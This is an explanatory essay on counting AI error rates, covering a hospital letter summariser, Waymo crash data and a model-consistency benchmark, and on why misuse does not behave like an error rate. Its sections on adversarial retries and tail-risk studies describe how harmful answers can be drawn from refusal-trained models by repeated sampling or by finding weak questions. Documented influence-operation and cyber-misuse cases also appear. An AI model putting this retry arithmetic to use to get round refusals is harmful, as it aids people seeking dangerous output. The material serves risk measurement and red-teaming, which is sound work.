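Letters by the same doctor are not independent test cases, because a habit that confuses the system once will probably confuse it again. Suppose the 3,000 letters came from 100 doctors who wrote 30 each, and the correlation between errors on two letters by the same doctor is 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9, so the test carries about as much information as 770 independent letters. Clustered errors, such as four of the six coming from one clinic, are a sign of this problem.

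Near-copies among test questions can make the margin of error much larger. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions to 18 AI models six times each, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent right. Treating all its answers as independent would give a margin of about 0.5 percentage points. But the questions come in groups of four near-copies, so Kelly and colleagues resampled whole groups and got a margin of 1.5 points.

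**The same source.** Valdenegro-Toro illustrates changed input data with a network trained on a sine wave between −π and π. The network cannot predict the curve correctly outside that range, and a test confined to the range would never reveal this. Real changes are usually less extreme. Suppose 2,700 of the hospital's test letters were typed and 300 were scans of handwriting, and the system made 3 errors on each kind. Its error rate is then 0.11 per cent on typed letters and 1 per cent on scans. If another clinic joins and scans rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the letters, the overall error rate rises to 0.47 per cent, above the top of the interval, although the rate for each kind of letter has not changed.

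The easiest way to detect a change is to track the inputs, such as the share of scans, the length of letters and the mix of departments, because staff can do this without knowing whether any summary is right. This tracking will miss a change in what the right answer is, for instance when doctors start using an old abbreviation for a new drug, so somebody must also keep checking a sample of summaries. But if staff check 500 letters a month and the error rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, they can expect to find two errors a month instead of one, and they will need a long time to be sure that the rate has changed. No sampling plan can correct for forgers, who choose their inputs deliberately and so break the assumption that new inputs resemble the tested ones.

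A developer who builds on another company's model may not control when it changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired one of the models they had used, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and routed requests for it to a newer one. An error rate measured on the old model would not have covered the new one, even though customers could still request it by the old name. Settings also affect the error rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 4.4 per cent of single answers wrong at a high setting for reasoning effort and 9.1 per cent at a low one, so a manager who turns the setting down to save money may double the error rate. Recording the version and settings with every output, and rerunning a small fixed set of letters each week, will usually expose such changes.

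Kelly and colleagues had an AI model grade the answers, then had a second model review those marked wrong. The second model flagged about 3 per cent of these as possibly right, or roughly 0.3 per cent of all answers. This hardly matters on a test where the models fail 2 to 31 per cent of the time, but a judge with the same fault would be useless for the summariser, whose whole error rate is below 0.3 per cent. The second model also did not check the answers that the first had accepted. Wrongly accepted answers are the greater worry for a hospital, because a tired reader may pass a fluent summary that omits an allergy.

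Two doctors who check the same summaries without conferring can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 5 serious errors and the other finds 4, with 3 in common. Together they have found 6. The first doctor caught 3 of the second's 4, which suggests that the first doctor catches about three quarters of all serious errors. The true number is therefore probably closer to 7 (5 ÷ 0.75). It will be higher if some errors are hard for any doctor to spot.

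**A fresh test set.** The interval is also valid only if nobody used the test letters to choose the system. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions on the same 3,000 letters, each with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent. Each version should make about 15 errors. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one makes 6 or fewer is slightly more than half. The developer would pick that version and report an error rate of 0.2 per cent with an upper limit of 0.43, and the true rate would lie outside the interval. A sign of this problem is that the system does worse on new letters than on the test letters. A developer can prevent it by setting aside some letters and testing on them only once. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private so that developers could not tune their models to them.

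### Counting crashes of driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the best example of a deployed machine learning system whose failures people can count. Crashes are visible, American companies must report them to the federal government, and decades of records exist for human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

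Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

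In three of the areas Waymo had no serious-injury crashes at all, and its page shows a reduction of 100 per cent for each. The rule of three shows how differently one should read these zeros:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human drivers' serious-injury crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo (3 ÷ miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
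| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles figure is strong evidence that the cars do better than human drivers. In Austin the conclusion depends on the type of interval used, because a two-sided interval would reach 0.18, just above the human rate. In Atlanta human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none. All of these zeros also call for caution because Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it has obtained one.

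The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent check. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, and 900,509 crash involvements of human drivers over about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so another hundred billion human miles would hardly narrow the interval. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human one, but it was based on only 2 crashes. An interval for that rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, which is too wide to support a conclusion in either direction.

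Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three readers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where that didn't happen. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, including 25 they were confident about and 39 they rated "maybe". Without those 39, Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million miles, or 88 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent. Including them changes the result by more than the full width of the sampling interval.

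The comparison group matters as much. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the area covered. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers on either basis, but the comparison is meaningless if Waymo's crash rate comes from one source and the human rate from the other.

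An error count also needs a denominator, such as miles driven. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. Teoh and colleagues judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo's former rival, might have warranted a call to the police, but they could not calculate a rate because Cruise's mileage was not public.

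These figures are good, but they cover less than "Waymo is safer than people" suggests. They apply to ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow, and they pool many versions of the software. They also exclude freeways. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists among its related stories a recall of almost 3,900 Waymo robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, a problem the figures could not reflect. Deaths are too rare to compare. In the IIHS data, human drivers had one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, so a fleet of average human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving Waymo's 50 million miles without one. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report deaths separately.

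### One system, several error rates

A system has more than one error rate, even when all the cases come from the same source, because users need different things from it. *Humanity's First Exam* measures several error rates on the same answers. Its questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details like names or layout but require the same skill.

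Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to each question to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on four tries out of four. If the model got *c* of the six right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model with five right out of six has an 83 per cent chance of being right on a single try, but only a 5/15, or 33 per cent, chance of being right on all four. Multiplying the four-out-of-four chances for the four questions in a family gives the strictest measure, the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

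The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. On the strictest measure they averaged 86 per cent. Four of the 18 models show how far the figures can diverge:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 4 tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family | Right on at least 1 of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
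| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 98.5% |

The strictest figure can't be calculated from the single-try figure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right only 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It actually does so 92.4 per cent of the time, because it repeatedly fails on the same few questions and almost never gets the others wrong. Asking it again therefore barely helps. The chance of at least one right answer is 97.8 per cent with one try and 97.9 per cent with four. GPT-6 Luna is less consistent, so four tries raise its chance from 74.8 to 85.4 per cent, but retrying only helps if someone can tell which answer is right.

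A second model is also a weaker backup than it looks, because different models can fail on the same question, as Butler and Finelli noted of separately written programs. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants together had only 11 failed answers.

The error rate also depends on the type of question. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On the strictest measure, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 93 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 48 per cent on visual ones. Two hospitals using the same model, one on typed letters and the other on scans, could therefore see quite different error rates.

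Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had already failed on it, so the test overstates how often models fail on ordinary simple tasks. It is much better evidence of how the rates relate to each other. The rates are also subject to sampling error. Even for models with at least one right answer in every family, the 95 per cent interval runs from 97.3 to 100 per cent.

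The summariser's serious error rate of 0.2 per cent is per letter, with each letter summarised once. If a patient has ten letters on file and errors are independent, the chance that at least one summary contains a serious error is about 2 per cent. A ward that reads one summary at a time needs the per-letter rate, but a researcher who feeds whole patient histories into a database needs the per-patient rate and would badly underestimate the risk by using the per-letter one.

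### Writing the rate down

"The system is 99.8 per cent accurate" leaves out nearly everything a buyer would need to know. A usable statement for the summariser might read:

> From March to May 2026, version 4.1 of the summariser made 6 serious errors in 3,000 letters, a rate of 0.2 per cent (95 per cent interval: 0.07 to 0.43 per cent, treating letters as independent). Three of the errors were in the 2,700 typed letters and three in the 300 scanned ones. An error was serious if it could change a patient's treatment. Staff drew the letters at random from those written in that period by three departments of one hospital, and nobody had used them to build or choose the system. Two doctors checked each summary against its letter without conferring, and a third settled disagreements. At 100,000 similar letters a month, the hospital should expect about 200 serious errors, and plausibly between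 73 and 435. Staff will count again in November, or sooner if the version changes or scans exceed 15 per cent of letters. The rate does not cover other hospitals or departments, later versions, errors that both doctors missed, or uses other than summarising real letters.

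## Why other people's uses do not behave like an error rate

The statement about the summariser covers only summarising real letters. Five differences make it hard to cover other uses in the same way, by counting misuses per million summaries and putting a confidence interval around the result. People can do harm with outputs that contain no error, they find uses that nobody listed, they choose their inputs, they respond to what the developer does, and they copy one another. A system can have some of these problems without the others, so it makes sense to check for each one separately.

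### Harm without an error

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a covert Russian campaign in Latin America that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the campaign Operation "Dark Clark". The operators ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and who did much of the centre's research in good faith. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)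 reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to produce fake material.

A tester who compared these outputs with the requests would probably have marked them correct, as they would the false medical letters. A lower error rate can even increase this kind of harm, because few people would use a summariser to forge letters if it garbled one in ten.

Counting a failure to refuse as an error works when the harm is visible in the text, as with instructions for making a bomb, but not for a progress report to a manager, which looks much the same whoever the manager is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who had ChatGPT write messages that might sound more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network approached American men in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf, and nobody could object to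 such a reply without knowing what the sender planned to do next.

A developer can test for this difference by giving careful reviewers a mixture of harmful and innocent exchanges, with no information about the users. If the reviewers can tell them apart, the developer can count the harmful ones like any other error. If they can't, staff have to look at whole accounts and at evidence from outside the conversation. The Russian operators wrote mostly in Russian, seemed to be in Russia, and disguised their connection because OpenAI does not allow access from there. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". But nobody can work out the total number of campaigns from the number caught, because nobody knows the detection probability, which is the chance that those watching notice a harmful use when it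 occurs.

The campaign is good evidence that people can do harm with correct outputs, but weaker evidence of how much harm ChatGPT added. Some claims about the campaign's reach come from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI also judged that this campaign and an Iranian one it exposed on the same day closely resembled campaigns from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

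### Uses that nobody listed

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that open-ended use makes a risk hard to estimate at every step. They borrow a method from disaster planning that divides a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the source of harm, such as an earthquake of a certain strength and likelihood. Exposure is the people and property within its reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would hurt them, which depends on things like building standards and evacuation plans.

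An engineer can begin to assess the hazard, exposure and vulnerability for a system that controls a city's traffic lights. The hazard is a malfunction that causes collisions, the exposed people are those on the city's roads, and accident records show how badly collisions hurt them. A general-purpose system is much harder to assess because people can adapt it to tasks that nobody trained it for. An engineer who can't list the uses can't list the hazards either, and so can't say who is exposed or how vulnerable they are.

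In a report they wrote with ChatGPT, the operators of the Russian campaign said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet covered the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. A risk analyst would have had to foresee a hoax on Peruvian schools (the hazard), an audience in Poland (the exposure) and the historical tension between Poles and Ukrainians (the vulnerability). None of the people affected had to be ChatGPT users, so counting users would not have identified them.

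Still, influence campaigns were on OpenAI's list, since the company had been publishing reports on them for more than two years. A nearly complete list of broad categories can still leave it unclear what will happen in each. Zanotti and colleagues accept that people can foresee many misuses, such as someone trying to make malware with a system that can write code. But they argue that nobody could assign a probability to this before large-scale deployment.

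Developers don't foresee some uses of a system, which is limited awareness, and foresee others without being able to assign them a probability, which is Knightian uncertainty. Releasing the system produces records that help them estimate the missing probabilities. Release helps less with unforeseen uses, because people keep inventing new ones. For instance, OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 for propaganda, but found that they also used it to advertise dubious medical products.

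Lehman and colleagues trace a similar gap to the mathematics of machine learning. The standard theory assumes a closed world, in which the cases a system meets in testing and in use come from the same unchanging source as its training cases. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but usually by asking the experimenter to specify what may change. In meta-learning, for example, a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, but the new tasks come from a range the researcher chose, so the closed-world assumption now applies to that range. Lehman and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify enough of the possible changes, because what happens next depends on billions of inventive people.

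They mostly worry about systems that fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas the false medical letters are an unfamiliar use in which the system succeeds. Their point about the experimenter still applies, because a developer's test set also contains only what somebody thought to put in it. Reducing failures in unfamiliar situations could even make misuse harder to foresee, because a system that handles unfamiliar tasks well has more uses that nobody tested.

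A developer can check how open the list of uses is by reading a random sample of real exchanges, sorting them by kind of use, and counting the kinds that appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that this count divided by the sample size estimates the chance that the next exchange will be of a kind not yet seen. If 40 kinds of use appear only once in 1,000 exchanges, about 4 per cent of new exchanges should be of an unseen kind. For a summariser that only hospital staff can access, the figure should be close to zero. The estimate depends on how finely the reader sorts the exchanges, and it counts a harmless new use the same as a dangerous one.

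### Inputs that people choose

An average error rate suits people who take inputs as they come, as the hospital does with its letters. Someone who wants the system to fail can keep trying until it does. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer on 1 input in 10,000, and that tries are independent. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

With 3,000 tries, the size of the summariser's test, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 26 per cent, so the developer would see none about three times in four. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 10,000 tries and 95 per cent with 30,000. Tries can be spread across many people. If the developer limits each account to 100 tries, a single account has only a 1 per cent chance, but 100 accounts together still have a 63 per cent chance. These figures assume that tries are independent, which real tries seldom are.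 Someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 10,000 tries, while repeating one bad idea may not work even after 30,000.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so even the same question can get a different answer each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models whose makers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first took the single answer that a model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each question:

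| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The questions were plain, with no attempt to trick the model. An automatic judge marked the answers, and the same arithmetic applies to its errors. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those false alarms alone would put 63 per cent of the questions in the right-hand column. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge did better, since false alarms at that rate would probably have shown up there too.

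Two systems with the same average error rate can also differ in which questions they fail on. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, and both systems average one harmful answer in 10,000. One fails at that rate on every question, while the other fails one time in ten on a single question and never on the rest. The two are equally safe for people who ask questions at random. But someone who knows the weak question needs only 29 tries for a 95 per cent chance of a harmful answer, compared with about 30,000 on the system that fails evenly.

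Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict the highest chance of a harmful answer to any one question in a large set. They estimated the chance for each question in a small set. The highest of these chances rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they could extend the trend to much larger sets. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1 in 1,000 the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, but the forecast is still far more informative than a small test that finds no harmful answers.

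The method depends on later questions coming from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues simulated adversaries who do not adapt. This restriction is serious because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Whether the worst case matters more than the average depends on how easily people can try again and how much they gain from one success. Doctors gain nothing from a bad summary, so nobody looks for one and the average is a fair guide. If trying again is very easy and one success is enough, as when someone wants a single piece of dangerous information, the developer should worry about the worst input that anyone can find. The developer can test this directly by paying a few skilled people to look for failures and comparing their success rate with the failure rate on a random sample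 of ordinary inputs. If the two rates are close, the average is an adequate guide.

### People who respond

Forgers, unlike doctors, will rewrite their letters to get past a filter. Computer scientists call one version of this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose pupils on this basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper treats the situation as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant, who knows the rule, changes his details if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs.

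Suppose the school wants families that own more than 100 books, a place is worth £500 to any family, and a book costs £5. Families will then buy up to about 100 books to get in. If the school sets the threshold at 100, almost everyone can reach it, so the school can no longer use the number of books to tell families apart. If it sets the threshold at 200, only families that already own more than 100 books will buy enough to reach it. The school then gets the families it wanted, but many of them have to buy books that nobody will read.

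The school can do this only because it knows what a book costs and what a place is worth. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where they could estimate roughly how much spammers would lose by changing their messages. For example, a spammer who removes the link to malicious software defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when these estimates were well off and spammers gamed the system only a little. A developer seldom knows as much about forgers. Keeping the rule secret may help for a while, but secrets leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

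*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalised the idea to any model whose deployment changes the data it is used on. The paper writes D(θ) for the data that appear once someone deploys a model with settings θ. The developer needs to know the error on D(θ), but a test before release can only measure it on older data. In one example, a bank charges people more interest if it expects them to default, which makes them more likely to default.

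Suppose 10 per cent of a group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. The bank predicts 10 per cent, and 15 per cent default. It retrains the model and predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20 per cent, where they would match the actual default rate. If every predicted point added a full point of actual risk, the predictions would never catch up. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets some technical conditions, but otherwise it may never converge.

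This can happen without anyone scheming. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe drivers leaving a concert who all follow their navigation system onto the fastest road and jam it. They also point out that the basic theory assumes the world has no memory, so a given model always encounters the same data, whatever came before it. This assumption matters a good deal for misuse, because forgers learn how to get round a filter, and one that worked well last year may do badly if the developer brings it back. Some later versions of the theory allow for memory.

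People also respond by moving to other systems. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the group behind it to a later operation that Anthropic, a rival company, had found. A fall in misuse on one system can therefore mean the misuse has moved to another. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

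A developer can find out whether people are adapting to a safeguard by measuring it twice, each time against new attempts to get past it that staff found without using the safeguard itself. If a filter stops 90 per cent of attempts in its first week and 90 per cent ten weeks later, few people are adapting. If it stops only 60 per cent the second time, the first figure held for a few weeks at most, and the developer should measure again at least every few weeks.

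### Methods that spread

Suppose 1,000 people want to forge letters with a system that blocks such attempts, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of finding a way round the block. If they all keep their discoveries to themselves, the developer can expect an average of 0.01 new forgers a year, or one per century. If whoever succeeds tells the others, the chance that anyone finds a way round the block in a given year is still about 1 per cent, but all 1,000 can then forge letters, so the average rises to about 10 new forgers a year. Copying therefore increases the total harm as well as bunching it together, whereas a shared failure among an insurer's customers only bunches the losses. Nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, so the developer could learn very little from a few years without a forgery.

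The Russian campaign was not the first of its type. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian group involved in efforts to influence the 2016 American election. A few weeks before the October case, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* described another campaign built around a supposed research website. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the site, not to write its articles. They seem to have copied at least one article from a Cambridge University Press original and credited it to the wrong professor.

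This repetition doesn't prove that one group learned from another, because one organisation repeating its habits would produce much the same evidence as several sharing a method. The evidence in the October case pointed to a reported successor of operations associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman who was also linked to the Internet Research Agency. Either way, the cases are not independent, so the difference hardly matters for forecasting the next one.

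When people share a method, the developer can block it for everyone at once if the system runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because people can keep using their old copies.

Counts of independent cases vary within a predictable range, so an unusual count can be a sign that cases are connected. If forgers work alone and staff find an average of 10 forgeries a week, they should find between 4 and 17 in almost every week. A week with 60 suggests a common cause, and similar wording among the 60 suggests a common method. The count could also rise because staff have become better at finding forgeries, so they should rule that out first.

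### Misuse that people forecast routinely

Some misuse of machine learning systems is ordinary risk, in that its losses can be forecast. Insurers and payment firms forecast losses from burglary and card theft every year, even though burglars and card thieves, like people who misuse these systems, choose their targets, react to security measures and copy one another.

In *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*, the cybersecurity scholar van den Berg (2026) places future events on a scale. A commuter's subway journey is at one end, because it takes a little more or less time each day in a pattern that anyone can record. A holidaymaker who prepares for every danger he can think of, but dies when a coconut falls on his head, is at the other. An event's place on the scale depends on how complex it is, how much good data exists, how well people can simulate it, and how much human intentions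 affect it.

In her view, digital systems tend to do badly on all four counts. New devices and code join the internet every day, organisations seldom share information about attacks, simulations can only use known attack methods, and many attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. She concludes that treating every digital threat as a calculable risk gives managers an illusion of control.

Van den Berg's own exception is email spam, which was a serious problem in the 1990s. Email providers gathered huge numbers of messages and learned to recognise the senders, content and style of spam. Spammers changed their methods too slowly to stay ahead, and the problem proved less complex than people had thought. Spam became largely predictable over the 2000s, although she warns that AI-written spam calls for new data and new techniques.

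Spammers act as deliberately as terrorists do, so human intention alone can't determine whether a threat is predictable. What people intend seems to matter more. Terrorists try to surprise, as van den Berg notes, while spammers want money and will repeat whatever worked before. She gives examples but no measured forecasts, and she admits that nobody can say exactly where on the scale prediction stops working. Her four criteria are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a general judgment about digital threats.

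The spam case and the older experience of insurers suggest what makes misuse countable. There are many similar attempts, somebody has a reason to record them, methods change more slowly than the records build up, and no single case can outweigh all the others. Routine fraud for money often meets these conditions, and covert political campaigns rarely do:

| Misuse | What helps people count it | What limits the count |
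|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Huge numbers of similar messages, which providers can scan | AI makes it cheap to vary the wording |
| Payments with stolen cards | Cardholders dispute the charges, and card firms keep records | Thieves change methods, so old rates go out of date |
| Romance scams | Many victims and a familiar script | Embarrassed victims may not report them |
| Forged medical letters | Employers and pharmacies catch some of them | Nobody counts the ones that pass |
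| Covert influence campaigns | AI companies publish some of the ones they find | Few known cases, and operators who work to stay hidden |

Even a good forecast of fraud usually covers a whole country or payment network. A developer wants to know how much its own system will contribute, which depends on what other tools fraudsters can get. Suppose romance scams hold steady at 10,000 a year while half of the fraudsters switch to a new chatbot. The national forecast will be right, but the chatbot's developer will still face 5,000 cases that it had no past data to predict.

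Forged medical letters could also be counted. If employers and pharmacies regularly checked a random sample of the letters they receive with the hospitals named on them, they would learn what share are forged, including forgeries they would otherwise have accepted. A year or two of these checks could support a forecast of routine forgery, such as false sick notes, but they would have to start a new count whenever a much better forging tool came out.

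## Searching for unplanned uses before release

Employers and pharmacies can start counting forged medical letters only after somebody has thought of forgery, so before release the summariser's developer has to look for uses that are not yet on its list. A search can add uses to the list with fairly little effort, and two separate searches give a rough idea of how many are still missing, but no search can show that the list is complete.

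### Capabilities, actors and gains

Security engineers call this threat modelling, which means working out who might attack or misuse a system, how they would do it and why. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted guidelines for anticipating the misuse of large general-purpose models, mainly for the companies that first develop them. An easy mistake is to start from the system's purpose. "Summarising hospital letters" brings to mind misuse by hospital staff and little else. A list of what the system can do brings to mind a good deal more:

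| What the summariser can do | Who else might want that | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Write fluent clinical prose from a few typed details | People who need a false medical letter | Sick leave, prescriptions or insurance payments |
| Find diagnoses and drugs in long records | Someone with stolen records | A quick way to pick out people to blackmail |
| Process thousands of letters an hour | An employer or insurer | Cheap screening of applicants' health |
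| Shorten a letter by leaving things out | One side in a legal dispute | A version that looks neutral but omits awkward facts |
| Put medical language into plainer words | Patients | An explanation of their own diagnosis |

Patients' use of the summaries is harmless and might even make a good product. It is still an unplanned use, because the developer never tested them on readers without medical training.

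The developer then asks what people of different skill and means could do with each capability. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted malicious actors into three tiers while OpenAI was releasing its early language model GPT-2 in stages:

- People with little skill and few resources, who may act out of ideology or plain curiosity. For the summariser, this could be an employee who wants a week off.
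- People with moderate programming skills who can build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. They might set up a website that sells sick notes.
- "Advanced persistent threats", meaning highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. An intelligence service might forge a politician's medical history.

Solaiman and colleagues thought that people in any tier might want money, political advantage or chaos. They watched online forums for signs of misuse and found some discussion, a few explicit plans and no large-scale misuse. They warned that state-sponsored groups are notoriously hard to monitor. Seeing few signs of misuse on forums is therefore decent evidence about the employee and the website owner, but hardly any about the intelligence service.

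The tiers' assumption that more skilled people are more dangerous has dated. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, gave a risk score to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The account holder's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explained about 8 per cent of the variation. The link could be stronger among attackers in general, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. The score also measures how worrying an account looked, not how much damage it did. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that point the same way. In one, a political activist with stolen access keys kept up attacks on several victims, which a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. A developer should ask what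 each actor could do with the system's help, and use the tiers mainly to judge how visible that actor would be.

How much a person gains from a system depends on the tools they already have. An employee who can download a template for a sick note gains little from the summariser, but someone who sells sick notes and needs 500 that all read differently gains a lot.

The search should also cover combinations of capabilities. Defenders classify attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of techniques, and all 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted one of its entries. Yet the actor with the highest risk score used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Unlike them, this actor had built an AI agent that carried out one step after another with little human help, and the catalogue has no entry for that. Someone who checks the summariser's capabilities one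 at a time could likewise miss a blackmailer who uses it to pick out victims and then write to them in the hospital's style.

### Letting outsiders try the system

The people who built the summariser are used to thinking of it as a summariser, so the developer should also pay outsiders to try it. AI companies call this external red teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for ways to make a system fail or do harm. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives outsiders' knowledge of subjects like regional politics, law and medicine as one reason for doing it. Scientists, for example, helped to test how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. For the summariser, a pharmacist and a former investigator of benefit fraud would be good choices, because they know which letters people accept without checking.

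Outside testers need some direction. According to *STAR* (2024), testers who explore freely tend towards flaws that are familiar or easy to exploit, and paying them to find harms that are easy to recognise makes this worse. The developer can assign each tester specific rows of the table and an actor to play, and leave part of the time free for the tester's own ideas.

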